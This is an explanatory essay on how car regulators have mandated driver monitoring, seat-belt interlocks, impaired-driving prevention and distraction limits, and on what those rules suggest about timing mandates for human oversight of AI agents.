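# Lessons from driver-assistance interface rules for mandating human oversight of AI agents

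## Takeover requests, driver monitoring and the question of timing

An interface mandate is a binding rule on how a machine must inform, warn, monitor or respond to the person using it. In cars, such rules cover warning lights and chimes, cameras that track the driver's eyes, and the number of seconds a driver has to take the wheel before the car stops by itself. Lawmakers are now writing comparable rules for AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that carry out multi-step tasks by using tools and acting on other systems. Since the 1970s, car regulators have worked on how to keep a person ready to correct a machine that seldom needs correcting, and AI agents now raise the same problem. Regulators wrote some of their rules before anyone could measure what those rules covered, and still have not written others years after the first deaths.

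### A drive in San Antonio

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling east on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, at about 75 mph. Ford's BlueCruise system was steering and holding the speed, in a mode that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel. The driver was following navigation directions to a charging station. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane. The car ahead of the Ford changed lanes just in time to avoid it, but the Ford hit the Honda without braking or swerving, killing the Honda's driver.

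The details come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). A camera on the steering column recorded where the driver looked. In the last five seconds he glanced at the road three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total, and spent much longer looking at the centre screen. The car gave him no warning. Ford had set the system to treat a driver as distracted after five unbroken seconds of looking away, and a forward glance of 0.2 seconds reset the timer. By that measure he was attentive, and the system logged him as such with medium to high confidence.

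If he had looked away for five seconds straight, the car would have alerted him in stages, first with a message on the display, usually with a chime, then with a continuous sound and a vibration, and finally by braking to walking pace or a full stop. Sensing whether the driver is attentive or available is called driver monitoring. Other systems do it by tracking steering-wheel contact, head position or eyelids.

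The car's own defences were weak in this situation, so avoiding a collision depended on the driver. Ford had programmed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph, because at that speed the sensors too easily mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking hard for nothing is dangerous. The separate emergency braking system activates only when radar and camera agree with high confidence, and Ford told the investigators that it did not expect the current generation to reach that level of confidence for a stopped car at night at motorway speed.

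Engineers classify such systems on a scale from 0 to 5 maintained by the standards body SAE International (2021). BlueCruise is Level 2, or partial automation. The car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must constantly watch the road and remains responsible. At Level 3, conditional automation, the car drives itself under set conditions and the driver may look away, but must resume control when the car issues a takeover request. Level 4 needs no standby driver within a limited area, and Level 5 needs none anywhere. SAE International's *Automated Driving*, an early summary of the scale, uses the term "request to intervene" for a takeover request, and UN rules use "transition demand". If the driver doesn't respond, a Level 3 car carries out a minimum risk manoeuvre, usually a controlled stop. UN Regulation 157 governs both the request and the manoeuvre.

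A Level 2 driver has to spot hazards the car misses, because the car can't issue a takeover request for a hazard it hasn't detected. Level 3 works only if the car detects that it is approaching the limits of what it can handle early enough for a person to resume driving. The camera in a Level 2 car therefore has to establish that the driver is watching the road, while in a Level 3 car it has to establish that the driver is awake, in the seat and able to respond to a request.

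### Why people stop watching

The NTSB attributed the San Antonio driver's distraction to overreliance on the automation. This mechanism is often called automation complacency, in which people check a machine less when it is usually right. The classic analysis, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), predates self-steering cars and covers the control rooms of process plants, with a few examples from aircraft cockpits.

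Her argument begins with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and automates every task a machine can do. The operator is left to watch the equipment and take over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both tasks.

Human monitoring fails because attention does not last. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the plant instead, but then someone must notice when the alarm is broken, and an operator who has seen the plant run well for a long time will not be checking. She observes that making operators keep a log does little to enforce attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

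Takeovers also go wrong because skills fade without use and because the operator lacks a current picture of the process. Workers who ran a plant by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone called in suddenly has to act on minimum information. Operators tend to be called in when something unusual has happened and the job needs more skill than normal. Bainbridge sees a more serious problem with monitoring, which she calls "an impossible task". The company installed the computer because it decides faster and on more variables than a person can, so no person can check its decisions in real time, only whether the results look acceptable.

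Bainbridge's paper is short and draws on a modest number of studies, and a motorway driver has more to look at than a participant in a vigilance experiment. The San Antonio crash came in the 26th minute after the driver started the car, which is close to the half-hour figure but doesn't confirm it, because he had been switching between manual and automated driving. Still, the argument has aged well. Strauch (2017) wrote the retrospective *Ironies of Automation* after retiring from the NTSB, counted about 1,800 scholarly works citing Bainbridge by late 2016, and judged the problems she raised to be unresolved.

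Her remedies matter to rule-writers as much as her diagnosis. She recommends automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, she holds that only a reliable automatic response will do, and that the plant should not be built if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. The minimum risk manoeuvre is the car's version of automatic shutdown, but it is less satisfactory because a car that stops in a live lane becomes an obstacle for the next driver.

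### The same job with an AI agent

Suppose a company tells an agent to remove duplicate records from its customer database and send letters to the affected customers. An employee can oversee this work at three moments. Before each deletion, the agent can stop and show an approval prompt, which asks the employee to allow that action. While the agent works, the employee can watch its activity on a screen and press a stop button if needed. Afterwards, the employee can review the changes and restore wrongly deleted records from a backup, but cannot recall letters already sent.

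Human oversight here means a person's ability to understand, check, stop or reverse what an AI system does, and their use of that ability. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires it by law for high-risk systems. Bainbridge's points apply readily to AI agents in principle, and the blog essay *AI and the ironies of automation* applies them to office workers who are meant to monitor agents. An employee approving an agent's two-hundredth deletion is in much the same position as an operator copying numbers into a log.

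### Who writes the rules for cars

Most countries' vehicle rules derive, directly or loosely, from the work of a UN body in Geneva known as WP.29. UNECE's *World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations* (2019), WP.29's own guide, describes two main treaties. Under the 1958 Agreement, countries adopt common UN Regulations and recognise each other's approvals, though each country chooses which regulations to apply. Under the 1998 Agreement, countries agree on global technical regulations by consensus, and each then puts them into national law by its own procedure. In 2018 WP.29 turned its working party on brakes and running gear into one for automated and connected vehicles, GRVA, which now drafts most of the rules relevant here. According to a Council of the EU paper on the 2026 votes, the European Union has exclusive competence in this field, so it takes one position for all its members.

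Europe and many other places apply these rules through type approval, in which an authority checks a vehicle design before the maker may sell it. The United States uses self-certification. The maker declares that a car meets the federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) later investigates defects and presses for recalls.

The choice between these systems affects when rules are written. Under type approval, an authority needs rules to judge a feature against, so regulators write them earlier, although the 1958 Agreement allows exemptions for new technology. GRVA's secretary, Francois Guichard, defended writing the rules first in The Star's *UN* (2024), pointing out that rules for electric vehicles were also ready before the cars reached the market. Under self-certification, a maker can sell a feature for which no standard exists, and the regulator can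 wait. BlueCruise reached American roads this way, with no federal requirement for its driver monitoring.

The NTSB investigates and makes recommendations, but it cannot compel anyone to follow them. In 2019 it asked NHTSA to require safety self-assessments from companies testing self-driving cars on public roads. *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, an NTSB page updated in April 2026, still lists that request as "Open – Unacceptable Response". Consumer raters have no legal power either, but buyers read their scores. Two raters, the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) and the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, already run driver-monitoring tests that the NTSB cites as a model for a federal standard.

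### Four forms of rule

A regulator who wants drivers to keep their eyes on the road can set design requirements or performance requirements. A design requirement specifies the device or signal, such as the position of a camera or the loudness of a chime. A performance requirement specifies a result that the maker must demonstrate by test, but not how to achieve it. The Mercatus Center, a think tank that favours performance standards, argues that firms know their own business better than regulators do, and that design standards can discourage or even outlaw new ways of complying.

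The San Antonio data show a weakness in that reasoning. The Ford would have passed a performance rule requiring a car to warn any driver who looks away for five continuous seconds. Makers build to the test, so if the test measures the wrong thing, the car's monitoring will too. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, accordingly advises decision makers to look closely at enforcement and unintended consequences before preferring performance-based rules.

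Process rules regulate the maker's methods rather than the product. Coglianese and Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation*, studied this approach in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection, where the law requires firms to plan towards a public goal but lets them decide how to reach it. The newest UN rules, for cars that do all the driving themselves, rely heavily on this approach. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), makers must run audited safety management systems throughout the driving system's life. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's note on the draft, describes the core of the rules as a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell, used instead of a single pass mark. WP.29 approved the package in June 2026, but the version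 for type approval is not yet in force because the United Nations notice (2026) gives countries six months to object, a period that runs into early 2027.

Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required makers to report crashes involving Level 2 systems, but they can report only the crashes they learn about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an owners' forum that Ford staff happened to monitor, and filed its report the next day or soon after. The NTSB now wants new Level 2 cars to notify their makers of reportable crashes automatically.

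### Too early or too late

David Collingridge gave the standard statement of the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still change it but do not know what harm it will do. Once they know, change "has become costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered the car's design and use, but nobody could have foreseen that leaded petrol or air pollution would be a problem. By the time the harms were plain, the car had become entangled with the rest of society. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, adds that by then groups with an interest in keeping the technology have formed.

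Collingridge gave up on better forecasting and proposed decisions that are easy to correct, so that people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can estimate the cost early on if prediction is as hopeless as Collingridge believed. He also doubts that ignorance is ever that complete. People could foresee the effects of the electric car in 1990, though it was new, far better than people in 1908 could foresee those of the car. Driver assistance looks more like Croy's electric car, because Bainbridge had described the inattentive supervisor decades before Ford sold driver assistance by subscription. Croy's objection about cost is also weaker for rules than for machines, since a regulator can usually say what amending a rule will involve.

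If knowledge comes gradually, "too early" needs a definition that can be applied to an actual rule. Whether a rule is too early depends mostly on three conditions.

One is a valid measure, meaning a test whose result tracks what the rule is meant to protect. Torque on the steering wheel shows that a hand is there, but not where the driver is looking. Even a gaze camera can fail to detect distraction. Eight days after the San Antonio crash, another Mach-E in BlueCruise killed two people in Philadelphia, and the NTSB found that Ford's camera could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

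The product must also be stable enough that the rule will still describe it when the rule takes effect. Software makes this harder. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), from the ITF, a transport think tank linked to the OECD, warns that a certificate may cover a system that no longer exists, because the code can rewrite itself after approval. That wording is strong, but an ordinary update from the manufacturer raises the same difficulty.

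The last condition is public acceptance. People have to live with the device every day, and if they resent it they will bypass it, switch it off or ask their legislators to repeal the requirement.

A mandate is premature if the authority sets it while recorded harm, a workable measure or public acceptance is missing, and it ends up repealed, evaded or outdated. It is delayed if it is absent or late even though the harm is on record and a workable measure exists. Both judgments should be based on what people knew at the time, which is hard to reconstruct. Acceptance is the least firm of the three conditions, because a rule can itself change what people tolerate.

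Which conditions must be met also depends on the type of rule. A design requirement needs all of them, because it fixes a particular device for a particular group of users. A performance requirement can still work when the product changes, but it is useless without a valid measure. Regulators can introduce process and reporting rules before they have that measure, and crash reports are one source of the data they need to develop it.

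## The 1974 seat-belt interlock and the 2021 impaired-driving technology law

NHTSA learned its hardest lesson about public acceptance from the seat belt. By the late 1960s new American cars had belts, but few people wore them. In cars from the 1968 to 1971 model years, 9 to 16 per cent of drivers wore a lap belt alone and 1 to 6 per cent wore both lap and shoulder belts, according to a survey that the National Academies cite. Publicity campaigns barely helped. The agency preferred passive restraints, such as air bags, which protect people even if they do nothing.

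According to *Buckling Up* (2004), the Transportation Research Board's review of belt technologies, carmakers could fit either passive restraints or a reminder from January 1972. The reminder was a light and buzzer that ran for at least a minute if the car was in gear and someone in front was unbelted. Nearly all carmakers chose it. Owners silenced it by buckling the belt and tucking it behind the seat, or by knotting the belt so that it could not retract. When passive restraints were delayed further, NHTSA required an ignition interlock on all 1974-model cars as a stopgap, starting on 15 August 1973.

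When a sensor detected someone in a front seat, the interlock kept the starter from working until that seat's belt was latched or pulled more than four inches out of its stowed position. The belt had to be fastened after the person sat down, so leaving it permanently buckled behind the seat no longer got around the requirement. If someone unbuckled during the trip, a buzzer sounded.

The sensor could not distinguish a passenger from cargo, so a heavy parcel on the front seat could keep the engine from starting. Drivers could not idle the engine or move the car a few yards up the drive without buckling up. The device also tested whether the belt was extended, not whether anyone was wearing it.

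### Belt use with and without the interlock

NHTSA introduced the interlock after very little testing. The Transportation Research Board found only one study the agency funded beforehand, a trial in rental cars by Cohen and Brown. Two larger field studies followed. Robertson (1975) recorded belt use at 138 sites in six metropolitan areas, and NHTSA's survey covered 19 cities.

| Study | No reminder | Buzzer and light | Interlock |
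|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Brown, rental cars | 23% | 49–51% | 56% |
| Robertson, six areas | 23% | 25–28% | 59% |
| NHTSA, 19 cities | not reported | about 28% | about 67% |

In the rental cars, the interlock did not significantly outperform the buzzer, but in privately owned cars it more than doubled belt use. People seldom tamper with a car they are about to return, which probably made the buzzer look far better in the trial than it was in private use. A third of the drivers in the trial said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car, and those with the more demanding systems were more inclined to do so. Cohen and Brown reported this in April 1973, four months before the rule took effect.

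Many owners disconnected or bypassed the interlock, as the trial had predicted. Even in Robertson's figures, two in five drivers of interlock cars wore no belt, and belt use fell as more people defeated the device. A survey later in the decade, reported in Automotive Fleet, found that belt use had fallen to 29.2 per cent in 1974 models, compared with 21.1 per cent in 1976 models, which had no interlock. When Senator Thomas Eagleton asked about disconnection in November 1974, NHTSA, whose rules covered only factory-installed equipment, replied that it had no regulations on the matter.

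### What Congress did

Members of Congress received a lot of angry mail. Time reported that the House voted 339 to 49 to end the requirements for the interlock and the buzzer. This change became law through the *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974*. Ford (1974) announced on 28 October, in *Statement on Signing the Motor Vehicle and School bus Safety Amendments*, that he had signed the act. He presented it as a renewed commitment to safety after a year with more than 56,000 road deaths.

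The ban (U.S. Code, 2009) barred federal safety standards from requiring, or accepting as a means of compliance, an interlock or any buzzer that sounded beyond the first eight seconds after the driver turned the key. NHTSA replaced the interlock with a light and chime lasting four to eight seconds. It then tested the new reminder on rental cars at Phoenix airport, where 13.1 per cent of drivers with the reminder wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8 per cent of those without. The agency therefore knew by 1976 that its rule had no detectable effect, but the law forbade it to require a longer chime.

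Congress lifted the eight-second limit in 2012, though NHTSA still may not require an interlock. The same act required the agency to start work on a warning for rear seats. The resulting rule, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2025), covers front seats too. If a front-seat occupant is unbelted, a warning must sound for as long as the car is travelling at 10 km/h or more. Manufacturers were to comply from September 2026 for front seats and September 2027 for rear seats. They objected that validating new software on one model usually takes 24 to 36 months, and that the rule left them 15 months to do this for all their models. NHTSA's interim rule of the same title (2026) moved both dates to 1 September 2028.

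An interlock rule that was in force for about fourteen months led to a limit that lasted almost 38 years. That limit was the main harm from the backlash, because it restricted a milder measure that might have worked. It is hard to establish how many lives this cost. NHTSA expects the new front-seat warnings to save about 22 lives a year, but that estimate is for a fleet in which most cars already have long chimes and more than 90 per cent of front-seat occupants buckle up. Warnings could have saved far more lives when belt use was below 20 per cent. However, state belt laws and their enforcement accounted for most of the increase in belt use, and the events of 1974 do not explain the twelve years NHTSA took after 2012.

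The episode also changed NHTSA's legal duties. In 1979 a federal appeals court held that the agency "cannot fulfill its statutory responsibility unless it considers popular reaction", a passage NHTSA quotes in the 2025 rule.

### Too early or too coercive

The argument that the interlock came too early rests on how much attitudes later changed. In 1973 no state required belt use, belts were awkward, and much of the public doubted that they helped. A 1978 poll found that Americans preferred automatic protection, by two to one, to any policy that forced them to buckle up, whether by interlock or by fines. Yet by 1992 state belt laws covered 93 per cent of the population. People had come to accept compulsion they rejected in 1978, which suggests an interlock might also have fared better after a decade of belt laws.

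The other reading is that the device itself was at fault. It disabled the whole car even for people doing nothing dangerous, such as a driver with shopping on the seat. The rental trial supports this reading, since drivers liked the systems less the more the systems required of them. A less restrictive interlock might have survived. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has since tested an interlock that lets the engine start but blocks the gearshift. The participants were 32 people in Maryland who had recently been cited for not wearing a belt. This kind of interlock could raise belt use, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*, but a trial of that size cannot show how voters would react.

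Congress restricted both the long seat-belt buzzer and the interlock in 1974, and their later histories help to show whether each was rejected because it came too early or because it was coercive. Carmakers have since brought back long audible warnings without a mandate. About 93 per cent of 2022 models have one lasting at least a minute and a half, far beyond the legal minimum, and NHTSA takes this as evidence that buyers accept them. The buzzer, then, came too early. Federal regulators still cannot require the interlock, even though nearly everyone in the front seats now wears a belt, so coercion is the better explanation for its rejection. The comparison is imperfect because today's chimes and sensors are also better made.

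The interlock was premature by the timing test. The harm was on record, and the measure tracked belt use, though crudely. But the public had not accepted the interlock, and NHTSA had evidence of that before the first 1974 models went on sale. A one-season trial in privately owned cars would probably have exposed the parcel problem and the disconnections at little cost.

### Section 24220

In November 2021 Congress ordered another device that can stop a car from being driven. Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act gave the Secretary of Transportation three years to issue a standard requiring "advanced drunk and impaired driving prevention technology" in new passenger vehicles. According to the definition reproduced in NHTSA's report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), the technology may monitor how a person drives and identify whether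 the driver "may be impaired", detect a blood alcohol concentration at or above the legal limit (0.08 grams per decilitre in most states), or do both. It must work accurately and "passively", which NHTSA takes to mean without any action by the occupants, and must then "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation".

This is a performance requirement, but Congress set no numerical standard for "accurately". The harm is clear. In 2023, 12,429 people died in crashes in which at least one driver had a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 or higher, about 30 per cent of all US road deaths.

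NHTSA missed the 15 November 2024 deadline for the rule. It had issued an advance notice in January 2024, which asked the public for information and drew more than 3,000 comments, but had gone no further. The statute allows the Secretary up to three more years if a standard cannot meet the general tests of US vehicle safety law, which require it to be practicable, objective and useful for safety. Meanwhile, NHTSA must report to Congress every year on why there is no rule.

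The February 2026 report gives three main reasons. First, no car in production can passively measure whether a driver's blood alcohol concentration is at or above 0.08. A public-private programme has been developing breath and touch sensors since 2008, and several states have put its breath sensors in test vehicles, but drivers have to blow towards those sensors. Most cameras already in cars are designed to detect drowsiness, inattention or sudden illness.

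NHTSA also lacks a compliance test for the technology. The test must be repeatable so that manufacturers can know in advance whether their cars will pass, and the agency cannot base a repeatable test on drunk volunteers. It has built a prototype device that imitates an intoxicated person's breath but has not yet validated it.

The remaining difficulty is deciding what the car should do when it detects an impaired driver. Keeping a parked car from moving is fairly safe, but if the system detects impairment during a drive, stopping in the lane may cause a crash.

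### The arithmetic of false alarms

NHTSA has not decided how accurate the technology must be, but it uses a figure of 99.9 per cent to show how many errors could remain even at high accuracy. Americans make an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year, so a system that misjudged one trip in a thousand would make about 227 million errors a year. NHTSA puts the total at "millions to tens of millions" a year, which is too low for its inputs. Errors in that range would require an accuracy of about 99.99 per cent or better.

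Nearly all the errors would affect sober drivers, because they make nearly all trips. NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. If each episode is one trip, about one trip in 1,800 is impaired. A system that is 99.9 per cent accurate would then catch about 126.9 million impaired trips, miss 127,000, and wrongly stop or restrict about 226.9 million sober ones. Only 36 per cent of its interventions would be correct. Someone who makes three trips a day and never drinks could expect roughly one false stop a year. To make false stops a tenth as common as correct ones, the system would have to clear sober drivers correctly about 99.994 per cent of the time.

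The calculation's uniform error rate suits a camera better than a breath or touch sensor. A camera has to infer drunkenness from eyes and steering, and tired people can look much the same. Most sober drivers have no alcohol in their blood, so a good breath or touch sensor should err mainly near the legal limit, which few trips come close to. A maker can also set the threshold high, which stops fewer sober drivers but misses more drunk ones. Because the law covers only new cars, the totals would build up over years. An error would still have worse consequences than in 1974, because a driver then could clear a false stop by lifting a parcel off the seat, while a sober driver wrongly identified as drunk has nothing to correct.

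### Where the law stands in late 2026

The campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), which supports the law, says in its *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026) that the technology "already exists today" and works without disturbing a sober driver. But NHTSA has found no technology on the market that detects alcohol impairment both accurately and passively.

Opponents call the device a "kill switch", although the statutory definition mentions no outside party who could turn off the car. In January 2026 the House rejected Representative Thomas Massie's amendment to cut off funding for the rule by 268 votes to 164, as Hoodline (2026) reported. Repeal proposals followed from Roy (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27*, in April, and from Burlison (2026), in *Amendment Offered by Mr. Burlison of Missouri*, in May. In July Representative Scott Perry put forward the No Kill Switches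 in Cars Act on grounds of privacy and cost, according to McGreevy (2026), in *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'*

NHTSA had still not formally proposed a rule by 24 October (Fix, 2026, *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE*). The February report sets no date, but according to a September article in *Reason*, the agency aims to finish by 2027. In June, NHTSA sought comment on a study of a prototype that would combine gaze, heart-rate and steering data. In Europe, driver cameras have been compulsory in all new cars since July, but they only have to warn the driver.

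Immature technology may not fully explain the delay, because NHTSA would quite possibly have missed the 2024 deadline even with a perfect sensor. Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) reports that Congress ordered 22 rules from the agency between 2012 and 2015, and that NHTSA had completed six by 2022, all late. Its staff fell from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026. The rule requiring rear-seat belt warnings took more than twelve years, although Volvo was already selling cars with them in the United States around 2009.

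Section 24220 meets the timing test's requirement of documented harm, but it lacks a valid measure and a settled product, and public acceptance is in dispute. The rule is overdue if MADD is right about the technology, but on NHTSA's more detailed evidence, a binding standard today would be premature. Congress may have meant the deadline to force the invention, and US courts let NHTSA set standards that require new technology. So far there is little sign that the deadline has had this effect. NHTSA could point to only one announced effort to bring alcohol-detecting cameras to production cars.

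The 2021 law is easier to defend than the interlock rule because its provision for delay has kept an unreliable device out of people's cars. But legislators are already trying to repeal its requirement, which no driver has yet experienced, and the law has so far prevented no crashes that its supporters could cite. If the Secretary uses the full extension, it will end on 15 November 2027.

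## Distraction limits, from voluntary guidelines to mandatory cameras

Distraction is easier to measure than drunkenness, because an observer or a camera can see where a driver is looking. Even so, American and European regulators relied for years on voluntary guidelines for dashboard designers on how long a task may take a driver's eyes off the road. Since July 2026, every new car in the European Union has also had to warn a driver who looks down for too long.

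### Voluntary codes

The European Commission issued a statement of principles for in-vehicle screens and controls in 1999 and revised it in 2006. Under these principles, drivers should be able to take in displays with a few brief glances and use controls with at least one hand still on the wheel, but there was no limit in seconds. Carmakers' associations in Japan and the United States also wrote guidelines. When NHTSA (2013) announced its own version, it judged the American carmakers' guidelines the most complete and up to date. According to the same notice, Paul Green traced those guidelines to the European principles and objected that the industry had drafted them without public meetings or well-advertised calls for comment.

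The American association, the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, did set numerical limits in its 2006 guidelines. A driver should be able to complete a task with glances of no more than 2 seconds each and 20 seconds in total. Ordinary radios and CD players were exempt. If a task exceeded these limits, carmakers had to block it only at 5 mph or more, so drivers could still use it in crawling traffic. The Alliance did not say how many people a carmaker should test, and NHTSA found that companies interpreted the guidelines differently.

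NHTSA's guidelines are also voluntary and cover equipment built into the car. They recommend that carmakers block activities such as watching video, typing messages and reading web pages or social media whenever someone is driving. They also say that most other tasks that require a driver to look at a device and work it by hand should pass a test.

### The glance test

To test a task under NHTSA's *Guidelines for Reducing Visual-Manual Driver Distraction*, the tester recruits 12 men and 12 women who don't know the device, six from each of four age bands. Each person practises until comfortable, then performs the task once while driving a simulator at 50 mph, about 70 metres behind another car. An eye tracker or video camera records every glance away from the road ahead. The tester replaces anyone who makes a mistake and has to backtrack. If mistakes occur in more than half of the trials,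 the task counts as unreasonably difficult and the carmaker should block it.

In the remaining results, at least 21 of the 24 people must meet each of three limits. That is the smallest number out of 24 that reaches 85 per cent, a common design standard in traffic engineering.

Suppose a carmaker tests how drivers pick a saved address from a touchscreen menu. One participant glances at the screen seven times, for 1.2, 1.6, 1.4, 2.3, 1.5, 1.8 and 1.1 seconds. The table shows that person's result and an invented result for the whole group.

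| Limit | This participant | People who meet it | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more than 15% of glances, rounded up, last over 2 seconds | 1 of 7 (2 allowed) | 22 | 21 |
| Glances average 2 seconds or less | 1.56 seconds | 23 | 21 |
| Glances total 12 seconds or less | 10.9 seconds | 20 | 21 |

This participant meets every limit, but four others needed more than 12 seconds, so the task fails. The carmaker should then disable the task whenever the engine is running and the car is not in park, including at a red light. It could also shorten the menu and test again.

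The limits still allow dangerous glances. The participant in the example could have extended the 2.3-second glance to 3.4 seconds and still met every limit. At 50 mph the car travels 76 metres in that time, more than the distance to the car in front.

Carmakers can use a cheaper test that needs no simulator. Twenty-four participants perform the task five times each, wearing goggles that alternate between 1.5 seconds of clear vision and 1.5 seconds of none. At least 21 of them must average no more than 12 seconds of clear vision, or eight openings of the goggles, per attempt.

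### Where the limits came from

The 2-second limit comes from crash research. In the 100-Car study, researchers at Virginia Tech recorded volunteers' everyday driving. Looking away from the road for up to 2 seconds had no statistically significant effect on the risk of a crash or near-crash, but the risk rose rapidly with longer glances.

The 12-second limit is based on how long drivers look away from the road to tune a radio by hand, a distraction people had long accepted. The Alliance had argued that no new device should distract drivers more than this, and it estimated that 85 per cent of drivers could tune a radio with 20 seconds or less of looking away. NHTSA kept this comparison but measured the time again. In its simulator, 90 people tuned the radio of a 2010 Toyota Prius, and the 85th percentile on their first attempts was 11.97 seconds. On Virginia Tech's test track, the figure for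 43 drivers aged 45 to 65 was 12.1 seconds. NHTSA also found statistical errors in the Alliance's calculation, and its own three estimates from the same data averaged 12.33 seconds.

The Alliance replied that modern radios are easier to tune and that the benchmark should be an analogue radio from the 1980s. NHTSA answered that the radios it tested met the Alliance's own specification. Richard Young of Wayne State University objected to the benchmark itself, because some people take glances longer than 2 seconds while tuning a radio. Other commenters said that NHTSA had not shown that tasks taking more than 12 seconds are less safe. That criticism is fair, because the limit was based on the distraction society already tolerated, and nobody had established that this level was safe.

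### Why NHTSA stopped at advice

NHTSA gave several reasons for not issuing a binding standard. Distraction needed more research, in-car electronics were changing quickly, and the available data were insufficient to estimate the benefits. People also differ in how they look at a screen, which makes it hard to write a test that gives the same result every time.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, wanted a standard rather than guidelines. It calculated from NHTSA's figures that police recorded a crash involving distraction from built-in equipment every 20 minutes. It also argued that looking away from the road is the same hazard whatever device causes it, so changing technology was no reason to wait. Volkswagen wanted NHTSA to delay even the guidelines until results were available from a larger study of everyday driving. NHTSA refused because waiting would have delayed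 the guidelines by about three years, and future research was unlikely to overturn basic principles such as keeping the driver's eyes on the road.

NHTSA conceded that its reasons did not necessarily rule out a regulation. By 2013 it had evidence of harm and a test it considered clear enough for carmakers to apply consistently. On the timing test, a binding limit on long glances was arguably overdue. The limit on total time would have been harder to justify as law because it rested on the radio comparison. The likely gain was also uncertain. Police recorded a distracted driver in 899,000 crashes in 2010, but named built-in equipment in only 26,000 of them and a mobile phone in 47,000.

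NHTSA had planned to cover phones in a second set of guidelines and voice controls in a third. It published a draft for portable devices in December 2016 (NHTSA, 2016), but it seems never to have finalized that draft or issued guidelines for voice controls. A driver who finds the car's own screen locked can therefore pick up a phone, for which NHTSA has offered only general principles and a draft.

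### Touchscreens and the return of physical controls

The 2013 guidelines did little to slow the spread of touchscreens. Carmakers can follow them using either buttons or screens, provided that drivers can complete the task within the limits. NHTSA expected many carmakers to conform and planned to test cars on sale, but it could not penalise a company that ignored the guidelines.

The guidelines also exempt the controls that matter most (indicators, wipers and the horn) from the glance test, because NHTSA regarded them as part of driving. That was sensible when every car had a stalk or a button for each. But Tesla has since moved the indicators in its most recent cars to touch controls on the steering wheel, according to newmobility.news' *Euro NCAP to punish manufacturers for excessive touchscreen controls* (2024).

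In Europe, the pressure to bring back physical controls has come from Euro NCAP, which rates car safety for consumers. From 2026, it gives full marks only to cars with buttons, stalks or dials for the indicators, hazard lights, horn, wipers and emergency call. In the plan that newmobility.news described, these controls were worth 5 of the 100 points for "Safe Driving". The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, presents them as necessary for a top rating in its *Euro NCAP*. But Sur (2025), in *Euro NCAP to penalise cars without essential physical buttons from 2026*, reports that a car without them can still earn five stars, though with more difficulty. Sur's account fits the small number of points better.

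Euro NCAP has in effect chosen a design requirement, which is reasonable for functions that have hardly changed in decades. A ratings body can also correct its mistakes quickly. By July 2026, in the new scheme's first year, *Safe Driving Driver Engagement* (2026) was already at version 1.2. It covers comfort and infotainment controls as well as driving controls.

### The EU sets the duty before the test

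The EU took the opposite course to NHTSA, making drowsiness and distraction warnings compulsory in Regulation 2019/2144, adopted in November 2019, before it had a technical test for either. The Commission then wrote the tests in delegated acts, which are detailed rules it issues under powers given to it by the legislature. Act 2021/1341 covers drowsiness warnings, which became compulsory in July 2022 for newly approved vehicle types and in July 2024 for all new vehicles.

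Rules on distraction took longer. Steering and lane-keeping data can reveal a tired driver, but Larkin (2026) points out in *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning Systems Now Mandatory Across All New EU Vehicles* that they are generally not enough to show where someone is looking. Carmakers typically need a sensor that tracks the head and eyes. The Commission adopted the distraction test in July 2023. The requirement for distraction warnings took effect on 7 July 2024 for new types of car, van, lorry and bus, and on 7 July 2026 for all new vehicles of these kinds.

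The European Commission's distraction act, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/…* (2023), since numbered 2023/2590, covers only long looks away from the road. Its preamble cites the "relative market immaturity" of existing systems, so the act was limited to requirements that carmakers could realistically meet. By July 2027 the Commission intends to adopt requirements that follow technical progress, including on repeated short glances and on drivers who are looking at the road but thinking about something else.

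Section 24220 also imposed a requirement before there was a test for meeting it. But the EU based its test on products that carmakers could already build, and when one of those products makes an error, the driver only hears an unnecessary chime.

The Commission did not put every measure on the same schedule. It also commissioned a study of systems that check whether the driver of a Level 3 or Level 4 car could take over. Huysamen, Collins and Wardle (2021), in *General Safety Regulation*, reported that nobody could yet draft technical requirements for these systems because few were on sale, experts disagreed about which driver states were acceptable, and cameras could not reliably detect some of those states.

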